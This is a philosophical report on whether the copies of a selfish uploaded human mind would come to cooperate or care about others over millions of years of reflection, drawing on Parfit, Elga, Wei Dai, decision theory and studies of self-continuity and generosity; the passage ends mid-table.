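# Whether self-interested uploaded minds converge on cooperative values over long periods of reflection

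## The question and the two upload programmes it compares

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run a model of it that thinks and acts as the person does. The technology does not exist, but philosophers and economists have written about it for more than thirty years, mostly to ask whether a person could survive the process and what an economy of uploads would look like. They have written less about what uploads would end up wanting.

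Suppose only one person uploads, she cares mainly about herself, and her copies have millions of years to think, alter themselves and deal with one another. The copies might still be selfish after all that time, or long reflection might lead them to care about others and build much the same civilisation as people would build if everyone uploaded on equal terms.

### What an emulation is and what it could do

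Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, follow an older roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in separating emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The thought experiment needs an emulation because the founder's actual motives have to carry over, including the ones she never put into words, since some of those may affect how the upload responds to an argument much later.

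Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes what "digital people" could do that humans cannot. Karnofsky mostly assumes that they are just like us, except that they are software. They could copy themselves instantly and accurately. They could run faster than a human brain, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster, or run slower to save money. A mind could live through a million years in a thousand years of outside time if it ran a thousand times faster, or in one year if it ran a million times faster. A temporary copy could do a job and then retire to a pleasant life at a slow, cheap speed. Because a mind would be a file, anyone who controlled the hardware could save it and later restore it to an earlier state.

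These powers would change how people find out what they want. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy spend several years at it and see how the copy turned out before deciding whether to take it up. She could have other copies study what she wants from life, let them form different opinions, and read their summaries. The same powers could also stop change altogether. Karnofsky imagines a ruler who programs the virtual environment to return to an earlier state whenever something he cares about, such as who holds power, is about to change. Fixing values or institutions so that later reflection cannot change them is usually called lock-in.

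Nobody is close to uploading a human. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to State of Brain Emulation's *Research Report* (2025). The wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's central nervous system published in September 2026 covers just over 166,000, as Live Science reported in *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A wiring diagram is also only part of what an emulation needs. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined online demonstrations that followed the map's release, in which virtual flies appeared to play video games. He notes that the map records how many connections run between neurons but omits how strong each one is, how long its signals take and what electrical properties the cells have. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. The start-up Eon Systems claims to have a complete emulation of a fly's brain driving a virtual body, according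 to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but when that article was written the company had not released the part that connects the two. Lifelike movement would not prove that a fly's brain had been emulated. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a model of a fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between them, and obtained highly realistic walking from this biologically meaningless combination. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press article by a co-author of the 2025 report, predicts the first human emulation within the next few decades but rules out the next few years.

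From here on, this report assumes that emulations are conscious, though philosophers disagree about this. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two camps. Biological theorists hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, while functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so the right program would be conscious too. Chalmers leans towards the functionalists. In his main argument, he imagines a gradual upload in which tiny devices, perhaps robots, replace a brain's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly the job of the neuron it replaces. The person's behaviour never changes. It seems incredible that her consciousness would vanish when one particular neuron was replaced. If it faded gradually instead, she would pass through stages in which she had lost much of her experience without noticing. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that she stays conscious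 throughout. The argument works only if a computer can reproduce what every relevant part of the brain does, which he assumes so that he can focus on consciousness.

The assumption matters because self-interest is a concern with how one's own life goes, and an unconscious program arguably has no life that could go well or badly. One could still ask how such programs would behave, but the answer would matter much less. Whether an upload is the same person as the original is a separate question, and even people with a practical stake in it disagree. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, questioned 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. As a group, they thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first for people preserved with today's techniques, but they disagreed about whether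 it would count as revival at all.

### One founder, or everyone

In this report, the founder is the person who is scanned, and her lineage is all of her copies, however much they later change. She is not cruel, but she is mostly indifferent to other people's lives and wants her own to be long and pleasant. A single scan produces a thousand copies, which are identical at first and diverge as each has its own experiences.

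They have ample computing power and millions of years of subjective time. Each can edit her own mind, for example by dulling a fear, sharpening a memory, or removing her indifference to strangers if she decides she would be better off without it. Nobody outside the lineage can threaten it. Other beings may exist, such as people who never uploaded, animals, or new minds the copies might create, but none has anything to bargain with.

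The conditions remove want and enemies so that the copies' behaviour is a better guide to what they care about. Hungry or frightened people often behave worse than they would wish to on reflection, and people who need allies often behave better than they feel. A kind outcome would also be harder to dismiss as pretence, since a lineage without rivals gains little from pretending. Reflection would still not be the only influence on the copies' values over such a long span. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) suggests that cheap copying may subject human values to Darwinian evolution again.

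In the comparison case, the equitable programme, a public body uploads everyone who wishes it and gives each an equal starting share of resources and of say in common decisions. If every upload had a vote, whoever made the most copies before an election would win it. *3 uploading*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that a person and all her copies share one vote and one set of rights, with a further rule for how they divide them. On that reading, each founder gets an equal share, and a lineage that makes more copies has less for each copy.

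For a fair comparison, the equitable programme must have the same total computing power, time, editing tools and safety from attack as the single-founder programme. It also contains selfish people, quite possibly including the founder herself. It differs in starting with a great variety of values and in dividing power among many people.

### Terms

Self-interest here means that the only or main thing a person cares about for its own sake is how their own life goes. A man acts from self-interest if he chooses between two jobs by pay, hours and commute, and never thinks to ask whether either job helps anyone else. Some writers use a weaker sense. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, for example, Wei Dai uses "selfish" to mean only that each human being apparently cares more about himself than about others. Almost everybody is selfish in that sense, but the founder is much more selfish than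 that.

Altruism is caring about others' good for its own sake. For example, a woman gives money towards a stranger's operation, tells nobody, and is upset to learn that the money never arrived. Cooperation is giving something up for a joint benefit, whatever the motive. Two neighbours who dislike each other might split the bill for a shared drain because each wants a dry cellar.

Reflection is changing one's values through information, argument, experience and imagination, in ways one endorses. For example, someone might visit a slaughterhouse, read and argue about it for some months, give up meat and be glad they did. Giving up meat because of a head injury would not count as reflection.

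Convergence means that people who start with different values end up with roughly the same ones. For example, a strict parent and an indulgent one might come to agree about what children need after raising three together. Path dependence means that the final values depend on where reflection started or the order in which it went. For example, two sisters might both serve in the army and study law, but in opposite orders. The one who served first comes to value loyalty most, while the one who studied law first comes to value fairness most, and neither thinks she made a mistake.

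If the founder's copies all agree after a million years, that does not count as convergence under these definitions, because they all began with the same values. Evidence of convergence would have to come from comparing lineages founded by different people.

### Three separate questions

The question of whether the copies would turn out well could mean whether they would cooperate with each other, whether they would come to care about anyone else, or whether the result would match the equitable programme's. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

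There is some reason to expect cooperation. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Whole brain emulation* suggests that near-copies would deal with one another a great deal, since they can trust each other, and might try to coordinate as clans. But the members of a clan might share work and hardware without conflict and still treat animals, or people who never uploaded, merely as resources.

If the copies do come to care about others, they might value happiness but give no weight to liberty, and fill their computers with contented minds modelled on the founder's. The equitable programme might have preserved monasteries, football and many ways of life that the founder saw no value in. Both civilisations would be altruistic, but they would not be the same in any demanding sense.

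Even if self-interested uploads do not converge on cooperative values, they may still arrive at institutions that a fair-minded assembly would also have chosen, provided they bargain well. Altruistic values would not guarantee peace, because altruists can go to war with each other over what is good for everybody.

Nobody seems to have asked this exact question in print. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a recent memo, mentions that emulations might take part in a "long reflection", a long period in which humanity would work out its values before acting on them, but goes no further. The closest early discussion is an e-mail exchange from March 2000 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his writing on the dangers of AI, and a correspondent called den Otter, who wanted to upload himself for openly selfish reasons. They argued over whether that plan was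 wiser than building a superintelligent machine to look after everyone. The opening post of *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* raises the possibility that the ultimate goals of very advanced minds, whether "humanborn" or synthetic, converge to a single point. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, wrote that both men agreed nobody knew whether such minds would acquire motivations of their own or keep acting on the ones they started with.

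Den Otter (2000), in a later message under the same title, gave different answers to the first two questions. He expected rival uploads to make deals rather than fight at bad odds, because they would fear mutual destruction. He regarded altruism as a compromise that suits weak, mortal creatures who need each other but becomes redundant once a self-sufficient mind can safely eliminate its competitors. Yudkowsky, whose replies he quotes at length, expected advanced minds to finish all reasoning about basic goals fairly soon. He also thought selfishness makes even less sense than altruism to someone who doubts all his own motives.

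Both men were offering hunches, and den Otter's argument does not prove as much as he wanted. If altruism evolved because it was useful, that explains its origin, but it does not follow that a mind which has it would drop it once it stopped being useful. Den Otter himself granted that everything is arbitrary in the end, which would include selfishness. It is harder to say whether a founder who starts with little altruism would ever gain any by thinking. Den Otter had a point there, since she would have no practical need for it.

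### Why the answer matters

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) argue that the choice of the first upload could determine the course of everything afterwards. They reason that the emulation would begin with the donor's personality and values and soon become far more intelligent than any human, so choosing the donor is something like choosing a god. They would look for a volunteer between 21 and 65 who has long been content with life, cares about everyone's welfare and has little appetite for power, criteria that the self-interested founder would probably fail.

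The long-run value of their advice depends on how durable starting values are, and they expect the emulation's own experiences to keep shaping it. If reflection converges, a selfish founder and a saintly one end up with the same values, so the choice between them matters little in the long run, though it may matter a great deal to whoever is alive in the meantime. If final values depend on starting values, the choice may be among the most important anyone ever makes. Even if reflection would converge, a founder who distrusted her future selves could lock in her values in the first week, before further thought could change them.

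## What self-interest means for a person with copies

Before the scan, the founder knows whose life she wants to go well. She has one body and one future, so "my life", "the life of whoever carries on from me" and "the life of the person most like me" all refer to the same life, and she has never had to choose between them. Once there are a thousand copies, these descriptions refer to different people. Which description she cares about partly determines how the copies treat each other and whether their selfishness could ever turn into something else.

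### Preferences that refer to their holder

An indexical preference refers to whoever holds it, as "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Suppose that two of the copies, Ada and Beth, wake up with identical minds, and each wants the sunny room for herself. In one sense they have the same desire, since they would put it in the same words, but they cannot both get what they want. Even identical minds can therefore want incompatible things. If each instead wanted the founder's old orchard to survive, its survival would satisfy them both.

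In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how anyone comes to have selfish preferences, given that nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter replies that a brain needs only a pointer, like a number that a computer stores to locate data in its files. The same number would locate different data on a machine with different files. Selfishness could similarly be a standing instruction to look after whoever the brain belongs to. Copying the brain would copy the instruction, but in each copy it would refer to a different person.

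Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent. It could value only what it perceives. It could carry a fixed description of one individual and promote that individual's good. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each new observation, stop caring about anybody who has not made the same observation. If Ada and Beth were built the third way, they would care about each other fully until one of them saw a "1" on her wall and the other saw a "2".

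Dai argues that only the fixed description is stable under self-examination, and that an agent of either of the other kinds would see reasons to become a different kind of agent. In a simple case from a comment under the post, an egoist who values her own experiences is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, she would want the chooser to pick the 2 units. Afterwards the chooser, if she is still that kind of egoist, picks the 1 unit for herself. The egoist therefore has a reason to bind herself before the copying, which matters a great deal for whether copies cooperate.

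### Four readings of "my interest"

Suppose Ada can either take 10 units of some good for herself and leave Beth with nothing, or secure 6 units for each of them. If Ada is self-interested, what she should do depends on what counts as her interest.

- On the instance reading, only this running copy counts. Ada compares 10 with 6 and takes the 10.
- On the lineage reading, all the founder's copies count equally. Ada compares a total of 10 with a total of 12 and shares.
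- On the survival reading, it matters only that at least one copy carries on. If both copies will live whatever she does, Ada has no preference. If the units pay for hardware, the details decide. Suppose that 6 units keep a copy running, that a copy with nothing stops, and that each running copy has a separate 10% risk of breaking down. Sharing then raises the chance that somebody survives from 90% to 99%. If a copy needs 8 units to run at all, sharing would end them both, and Ada takes the 10.
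- On the similarity reading, everyone counts in proportion to how much they resemble Ada. If Beth's good has weight *s*, where 1 means a perfect match, sharing is worth 6 + 6*s* to Ada. That exceeds 10 when *s* is above two-thirds. An hour after the copying she shares, but after long enough apart she does not.

All four readings could look like ordinary selfishness in someone who had never been copied. Only the similarity reading gives any weight to people outside the lineage, and that weight may be small. If Ada gives a stranger's good 0.05 times the weight of her own, she helps him when he would gain more than twenty times what she would lose.

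The instance reading is also hard to apply before the copying, because the founder cannot yet say which copy "this" one will be. If she assumes an even chance of being either copy, taking the 10 is worth 5 units to her on average and sharing is worth 6. She therefore hopes that her copies will share, but Ada, who has exactly the same values and knows which copy she is, will take the 10.

### Dr. Evil and the hundred simulations

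In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga asks what a purely selfish person should do when he may be a copy. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate's experiences are indistinguishable from his, and the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him.

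Dr. Evil does not care what happens to duplicates. Elga argues that he should surrender anyway, because he should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or Dr. Evil. His memories of growing up do not help him tell which he is, since the duplicate has them too.

Elga argues for the even odds with a thought experiment. A man called Al falls asleep, and researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Whatever the result, they duplicate him, and both men wake up in the same state of mind. As far as each man can tell, he could be in any of four situations: heads and Al, heads and duplicate, tails and Al, or tails and duplicate. Elga makes three claims about what each man should believe when he wakes.

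1. The chance of heads is 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he learned that he was Al, the chance of heads would still be 10%, because the duplication goes ahead either way.
3. If he learned that he was in either "heads and Al" or "tails and duplicate", the chance of heads would again be 10%.

The second claim makes "heads and Al" one-ninth as likely as "tails and Al", and the third makes it one-ninth as likely as "tails and duplicate". The two tails situations are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a 90% chance overall, each has a 45% chance. "Heads and Al" then has a 5% chance, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". His total chance of being Al is 50%.

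Most of the dispute is about the third claim. Elga defends it by imagining that the researchers wake Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and put the other man into a coma. Whoever wakes up knows that he is in one of the two situations that the claim mentions. Elga argues that this man has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10% chance. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) reply that this is circular, because nobody could justify the third claim without already assuming that each man should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A gambler who knows that a coin is fair knows the odds, but someone who has no idea which of two people he is may have no basis for assigning any odds, including 50%.

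Elga himself dislikes one consequence. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that all had his experiences and would be tortured if they surrendered. He would then have to think that he was probably one of them. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could then make millions.

Elga's argument, even if correct, changes what Dr. Evil should believe, not what he values. On the instance reading, he surrenders because he might be the duplicate in the laboratory. On the lineage or similarity reading, he would have a reason to surrender even if he were certain of being the original, because a perfect duplicate's pain would count as much as his own. On the survival reading, he could ignore the message because one Dr. Evil will be safe on the moon whatever the Force does.

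Not knowing which copy she is can make a selfish copy behave as if she cared about others. Suppose that Ada and Beth wake in identical sealed rooms, and each has to say whether a machine should give 10 units to the occupant of room 1 or 6 units to each of them. If Ada gives herself even odds of being in room 1, she prefers sharing, because it gives her 6 units for certain and the other option gives her an average of 5. If she thought it more than 60% likely that she was in room 1, she would ask for the 10. Once she opens the door and sees that she is in room 1, she wants the 10. The founder's copies will know which copy they are for nearly all of their million years, so this kind of ignorance is a weak basis for lasting kindness.

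The best support for the survival reading is a case in Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. You learn that you and everyone else live in a simulation, and that a hundred identical copies of it are running in sync. The organisation that runs them is short of money. It can shut down 99 and keep the last one running until the end of the universe, or it can take a fair bet with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all.

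Either way, the expected number of surviving copies is one, so someone who adds up the good of all the copies should be indifferent. A commenter points out that someone who cares only about this particular instance should be indifferent too, because it has a 1% chance of surviving in both cases. Dai, however, prefers the certainty of one copy surviving. He guesses that most people would agree, because extra identical copies seem to add little as long as one lives on. He calls this intuition "identical copy immortality" and says he does not know how to fit it into egoism or any other standard ethical theory.

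Commenters raise some good doubts. One notes that human intuitions evolved where nobody could be copied, and adds that indifference between the two options would start to look reasonable if somebody else were certain to keep another fifty copies running. Others discuss pain, and one quotes a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who found it implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. If that is right, a second copy's suffering counts in full even though its survival seems to add little, and the survival reading leaves that suffering out.

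Dai's copies also never diverge, while the founder's start diverging immediately. After a year, Ada has friendships and unfinished projects that no other copy has, and shutting her down destroys them even if 999 others keep running. So the survival reading is plausible for backups but much less plausible for copies with lives of their own.

That leaves the instance, lineage and similarity readings. Ordinary intuition seems to favour the instance reading. Chalmers imagines having a molecule-for-molecule twin. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, the twin's survival might be some consolation, but from a self-interested point of view Chalmers would still be much worse off than if the twin had died instead. Ada would probably feel the same about Beth. But she would have to say what makes a person a year from now "the same instance" as her, and the best-known argument for leaving self-interest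 behind starts from that question.

### From personal identity to impartial concern

The argument, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made mainly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), begins with a person who divides. Suppose surgeons could move each half of a woman's brain into a new body, and each half could sustain her memories and character on its own. If only one half survived the operation, most people would say that she had survived, whichever half it was. If both survived, there would be two people, and she could not be identical to both because they are not identical to each other. Yet it would be strange to say that she had died, when either half alone would have been enough to save her.

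Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. In his view, a woman who divides into two people has a relation to both of them that gives her everything worth having in survival. He called it relation R, and it consists roughly of memories, intentions and character traits carrying over from one person to the next. Chalmers applies the same idea to an upload that leaves the original brain intact. He thinks calling this a case of division is the best reply open to people who believe they could survive uploading.

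Applied to the founder, the whole argument goes like this:

1. When a person divides, identity is not what matters.
2. What matters is psychological continuity.
3. Psychological continuity comes in degrees.
4. After enough change, a distant copy is related to the founder hardly more than a stranger is.
5. So it is arbitrary for the founder to favour her distant copies over strangers.

If this argument works, it leads from selfishness to something close to impartial concern without relying on sympathy. It would also matter more to an emulation than to a human, because humans die before changing very much.

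The founder could refuse the first two steps. Many philosophers think a person is a living organism, or that identity is a further fact beyond body and psychology. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. A founder who considers this death would regard her copies as other people from the start. She would have no special reason to favour her lineage, but she would also have no reason to care about anyone else.

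The word "continuity" obscures a difficulty in the next two steps. Ada today remembers yesterday, yesterday's Ada remembered the day before, and so on back to the founder. This chain of overlapping links need never break, even if all of the founder's own memories disappear over a million years. Direct connections, such as memories Ada still has or plans she is still pursuing, do fade. Parfit called these "connectedness", and the argument works only if connectedness matters a good deal. If an unbroken chain is enough, the last copy in the lineage is as fully related to the founder as the first, while strangers are not related to the founder at all.

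If survival comes in degrees, one could hold that a person in Chalmers's gradual upload largely survives each replacement but survives the whole process only to a small degree, so that it slowly kills her. Chalmers calls this view counterintuitive and finds it very plausible that she survives throughout. The founder could say the same about a long life of gradual change.

If connectedness is what matters, copies have less self-interested reason to share as they lose what they have in common. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each copy keeps a random 99% of what is left of the founder's memories and traits each year. After *t* years, the fraction that Ada and Beth still have in common is 0.99 to the power 2*t*. It falls below two-thirds after about twenty years. On the similarity reading, Ada then takes the 10 units instead of sharing. The fraction is 13% after a century and close to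 zero after five centuries, when each copy has less than 1% of the founder's memories and traits left. A slower steady loss would eventually have the same effect, and the copies have millions of years.

Until then the copies are more like one another than like strangers, so favouring the lineage is not arbitrary. They also need not lose this similarity steadily. A mind stored as a file can restore old memories, and a founder who understood the argument but disliked its conclusion could instruct her copies to change as little as possible. But Beth and a stranger also both fear pain and enjoy company, and if such similarities count, the gap between copies and strangers was smaller from the start than it seemed.

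People's sense of connection to their future selves does fade in roughly this way. In a pilot study for Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols's *Selfless giving* (2013), participants rated how connected they felt to themselves at various points in the future and to each of the ten people closest to them, excluding partners and children. On average, they felt more connected to the closest friend on the list than to themselves in twenty years. But even fifty years ahead, they felt more connected to themselves than to the tenth person, who could be an acquaintance. This suggests that friends overtake the future self within decades, while acquaintances might take much longer, if they ever do.

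The last step has the most serious problem. Suppose the founder agrees that she has no better reason to care about a distant copy than about a stranger. She could make her concern consistent either by caring more about the stranger or by no longer caring about the copy, and the argument gives her no reason to prefer one over the other. Parfit wrote that his own change of mind left him both less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others. But he is only one person, and he may already have cared a good deal about others.

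A founder who took the other option would become short-sighted. She might use up her computing budget in the first century, since she would have no more reason to save it for the copies of year 10,000 than for anybody else. She would be no kinder to strangers.

She could also accept every step of the argument and remain just as self-interested. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, thought it undeniable that the difference between one individual and another is real and fundamental, and that each person is concerned with their own existence in a way they are not concerned with anyone else's. In *The Methods of Ethics* he concluded that it is reasonable to pursue one's own happiness and also reasonable to pursue everyone's, and that reason alone cannot settle which to pursue when the two conflict. This is usually called the dualism of practical reason. Parfit's argument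 weakens the case for self-interest, because it denies that the boundary between people is as deep as Sidgwick supposed.

Even so, a preference can persist after its justification fails. Ada may simply mind her own pain more, without ever having believed that some deep fact about identity makes it matter more. If someone objects that this is arbitrary, she can reply that her fondness for the sea is arbitrary too, and that she doesn't intend to give that up.

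It is less clear whether that reply would satisfy her for a million years. Dai observes that humans judge their values partly by those values and partly by something harder to define, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy". A mind that began by caring about everyone and narrowed its concern with each observation might come to regard the narrowing as a mistake and restore its original values, in which case it would no longer be selfish. Or it might freeze its values as they are. Dai says he does not know what to conclude. For the founder, much would depend on whether she minds being arbitrary, which the definition of self-interest does not settle.

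### How people respond to a changing self

Psychologists have tested whether people who expect to change, or who deny having a lasting self, care less about themselves and more about others, though nobody can test this on uploads.

Bartels and colleagues found some support for Parfit's prediction. In three of their studies, participants had a 25% chance of winning $6 and decided in advance how much of it to give to Save the Children. Half would receive the money in a week and half in a year. The first study asked 125 people recruited online how much they expected to change. Those who felt less connected to the person they would be in a year gave more, but only when the money was a year away, and the correlation was modest (r = −0.26).

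The next two studies, with 155 people online and 140 students, manipulated the belief. Some participants read a passage about research suggesting that people's characteristics stay stable, and others read that they change. In both studies, those who read about change gave significantly more of next year's money but no more of next week's.

This pattern fits the short-sighted response at least as well as the generous one. Participants had to split all the money between their future selves and the charity, so those who cared less about their future selves would tend to give more, even if they cared no more than before about children in need. Bartels and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. In the student study, those who had read about change were also less willing to wait for larger payments to themselves. They chose the later payment 18 times out of 32 on average, compared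 with 22 for the others. Bartels and Rips (2010), in *Psychological connectedness and intertemporal choice*, had already found that people discount future benefits more heavily when they feel less connected to the self who will enjoy them.

Bartels and colleagues add that their prediction applies only where people already have some motive to help others. A typical participant has such a motive, but the founder has very little. If she discounted her distant future, she might let strangers have her computing power in the year 10,000, but she would keep this year's.

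Their fourth study comes closer to the similarity reading. Sixty-eight people divided a hypothetical $155 between one of their friends now and themselves at some later date. They gave the friend more when they felt more connected to the friend than to that future self. The averages across the 21 decisions correlated strongly (r = 0.71), but the link was weaker within one person's choices, with a typical correlation of 0.10 or 0.34 depending on which task came first. So people seem to extend something like self-concern to others who feel close to them, which is encouraging for Beth but less so for strangers.

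These studies are not conclusive. The sums were small, and Bartels and colleagues mention a finding that points the other way. Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson (2012) linked a stronger connection to the future self with fewer unethical acts towards others. In a related paper, *To Know and to Care*, Bartels and Urminsky (2015) reported that feeling connected to one's future self changes how people respond to reminders of what else their money could buy. A 2026 replication found no such effect, though it did not test charitable giving.

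Reading a paragraph about personal change is a mild intervention compared with spending years studying the doctrine that there is no self. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics who had studied this doctrine for years, from two settlements in India, with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. They expected the monastics to fear death less and to be more generous.

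The monastics professed the doctrine. The researchers asked 520 people how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 to 100. The monastics averaged 6, the Americans 79, and the other groups between 49 and 57. Every monastic answered zero for five years ahead. When asked how they coped with the prospect of death, 95% of the monastics ticked the statement that no self stays the same over time anyway.

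Nearly 1,600 people then filled in a questionnaire about fear of death, with four items on the destruction of the self. On a scale from 1 to 7, the monastics averaged 5.7 on these items, and every other group averaged between 3.0 and 3.7. Thirty Buddhist scholars, asked to answer as a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.2. But on the questionnaire as a whole, the monastics scored about the same as most of the other groups.

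The generosity test asked 1,181 people to imagine that they had six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more. If they did not take it, the dose would go to a stranger with the same disease. Participants said whether they would keep the dose if it would give the stranger a month or less, two months, and so on up to more than five years. Among the monastics, 72% would keep it even when the stranger stood to gain more than five years. The figure was 34% for the Hindus, 31% for the nonreligious Americans and 26% for the Christians. The researchers did not give this test to lay Buddhists.

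The monastics say that the person who would enjoy those extra months, between half a year and a year from now, is barely connected to the one making the choice. Parfit's reasoning implies that they should have found the dose unusually easy to give away.

The comparison is limited because nobody assigned people to monasteries at random, and monastics in India differ from American internet users in many ways besides their view of the self. Nichols and colleagues also note that the monastics might think their own lives do more good than a random stranger's, or might be more honest. The study still counts against the idea that someone who sincerely accepts the premises of Parfit's argument will drift towards its conclusion, but it does not show that denying the self makes people selfish.

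Nichols and colleagues favour the explanation that the monastics still feel like lasting selves. When they remember a childhood event, it seems to have happened to *them*, whatever they believe about selves. Buddhist philosophers have long distinguished a philosophical attachment to the self, which argument can remove, from an innate one, which only prolonged meditation can remove. Emulations copied from a human brain would start with the innate kind. The founder's copies could in principle edit it out, but a copy who still felt it would need some reason to want to do so.

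None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study doesn't show what happens when people lose the feeling as well as the belief. *Embracing change*, a paper on regular users of the psychedelic ayahuasca, cites work in which mindfulness training reduced explicit fear of death. It is unclear whether such training would also lead anyone to hand over the medicine.

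## Why copies might cooperate, and with whom

Parfit's argument would change what a selfish person cares about. Cooperation doesn't require that change, since two people can both gain from an arrangement without either caring about the other. Suppose Ada cares only about herself and not about her other copies. She may still have good reasons to help Beth, another copy in her lineage, but those reasons may not extend to anyone outside it.

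### A dilemma against one's own copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common view is that the puzzle shows a conflict between individual and group rationality.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) describes a prisoners' dilemma with money. Ada and Beth sit in separate rooms, and each can take or leave a thousand dollars. Each receives a million dollars if the other leaves her thousand. Whatever Beth does, Ada gets a thousand dollars more by taking the money. But they get only a thousand each if both take it, and a million each if both leave it.

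In Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle, a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave a visible thousand alone. Lewis points out that one could predict your choice by putting a replica of you in the same situation and watching what it does. Beth is a replica of Ada, and Ada gets her million only if Beth leaves her own thousand alone, so Lewis concludes that the two puzzles are the same.

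If Ada reasons causally, she considers only what her choice brings about. She cannot affect what happens in Beth's room, so she should take the thousand. Lewis accepts this conclusion no matter how alike the two are or how certain they are that they will decide alike. Ada could instead reason evidentially, by considering what she would learn from her own choice. If Beth has the same mind and an identical room, Ada can expect Beth to make the same choice. She can then expect a million if she leaves the thousand and only a thousand if she takes it, so she should leave it.

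The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in 1983 and coined the word "superrationality" for it. He wrote to twenty friends and colleagues, asking each to cooperate or defect without communicating with the others. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a simplified version in which cooperating adds $2 to everyone else's payoff and defecting adds $5 to one's own. Each person gets $38 if everyone cooperates but only $5 if everyone defects. Hofstadter argued that rational people will all find the right answer, so each should pick the option that is best when everybody picks it. He compared this to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it.

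Fourteen of the twenty defected. One of them, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others were thinking much as he was. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he estimated that about a third of them would cooperate and calculated that he would then earn three times as much by defecting. He treated his inclinations as evidence about what the others would do, but he didn't treat his final decision the same way, even though the others could make the same calculation and also decide to defect.

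Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured the causal answer and about 20% the evidential one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour the causal answer. Experiments cannot settle the matter. If Ada leaves the thousand and receives a million, Lewis can still say that Beth would have left hers anyway and that Ada gave up a thousand dollars for nothing.

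A standard objection to evidential reasoning imagines a gene that makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. People who chew gum die of abscesses far more often than people who don't, but chewing itself cuts the death rate from 99% to 89% among those with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among the rest. An evidential reasoner still seems bound to give up gum, because chewing it would be evidence of having the gene. Oesterheld replies that the gene causes the chewing, whereas Ada and Beth decide alike because they carry out the same reasoning, as two calculators given the same sum show the same answer. Some decision theories, including one by Yudkowsky, recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a copy.

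### How alike the copies must be

A donation game makes it possible to calculate how much likeness cooperation needs. Each player can pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. Let *p* be the chance that Beth gives if Ada gives, and *q* the chance that Beth gives if Ada does not. By evidential reasoning, giving is worth *pb* − *c* to Ada and keeping is worth *qb*. Giving is therefore better when

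(*p* − *q*)*b* > *c*.

If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, *p* − *q* must be more than one third.

| What Ada believes about Beth | *p* | *q* | Worth of giving | Worth of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She will certainly do the same | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| She will probably do the same | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| She is only slightly likelier than not to do the same | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| She is generous whatever Ada does | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

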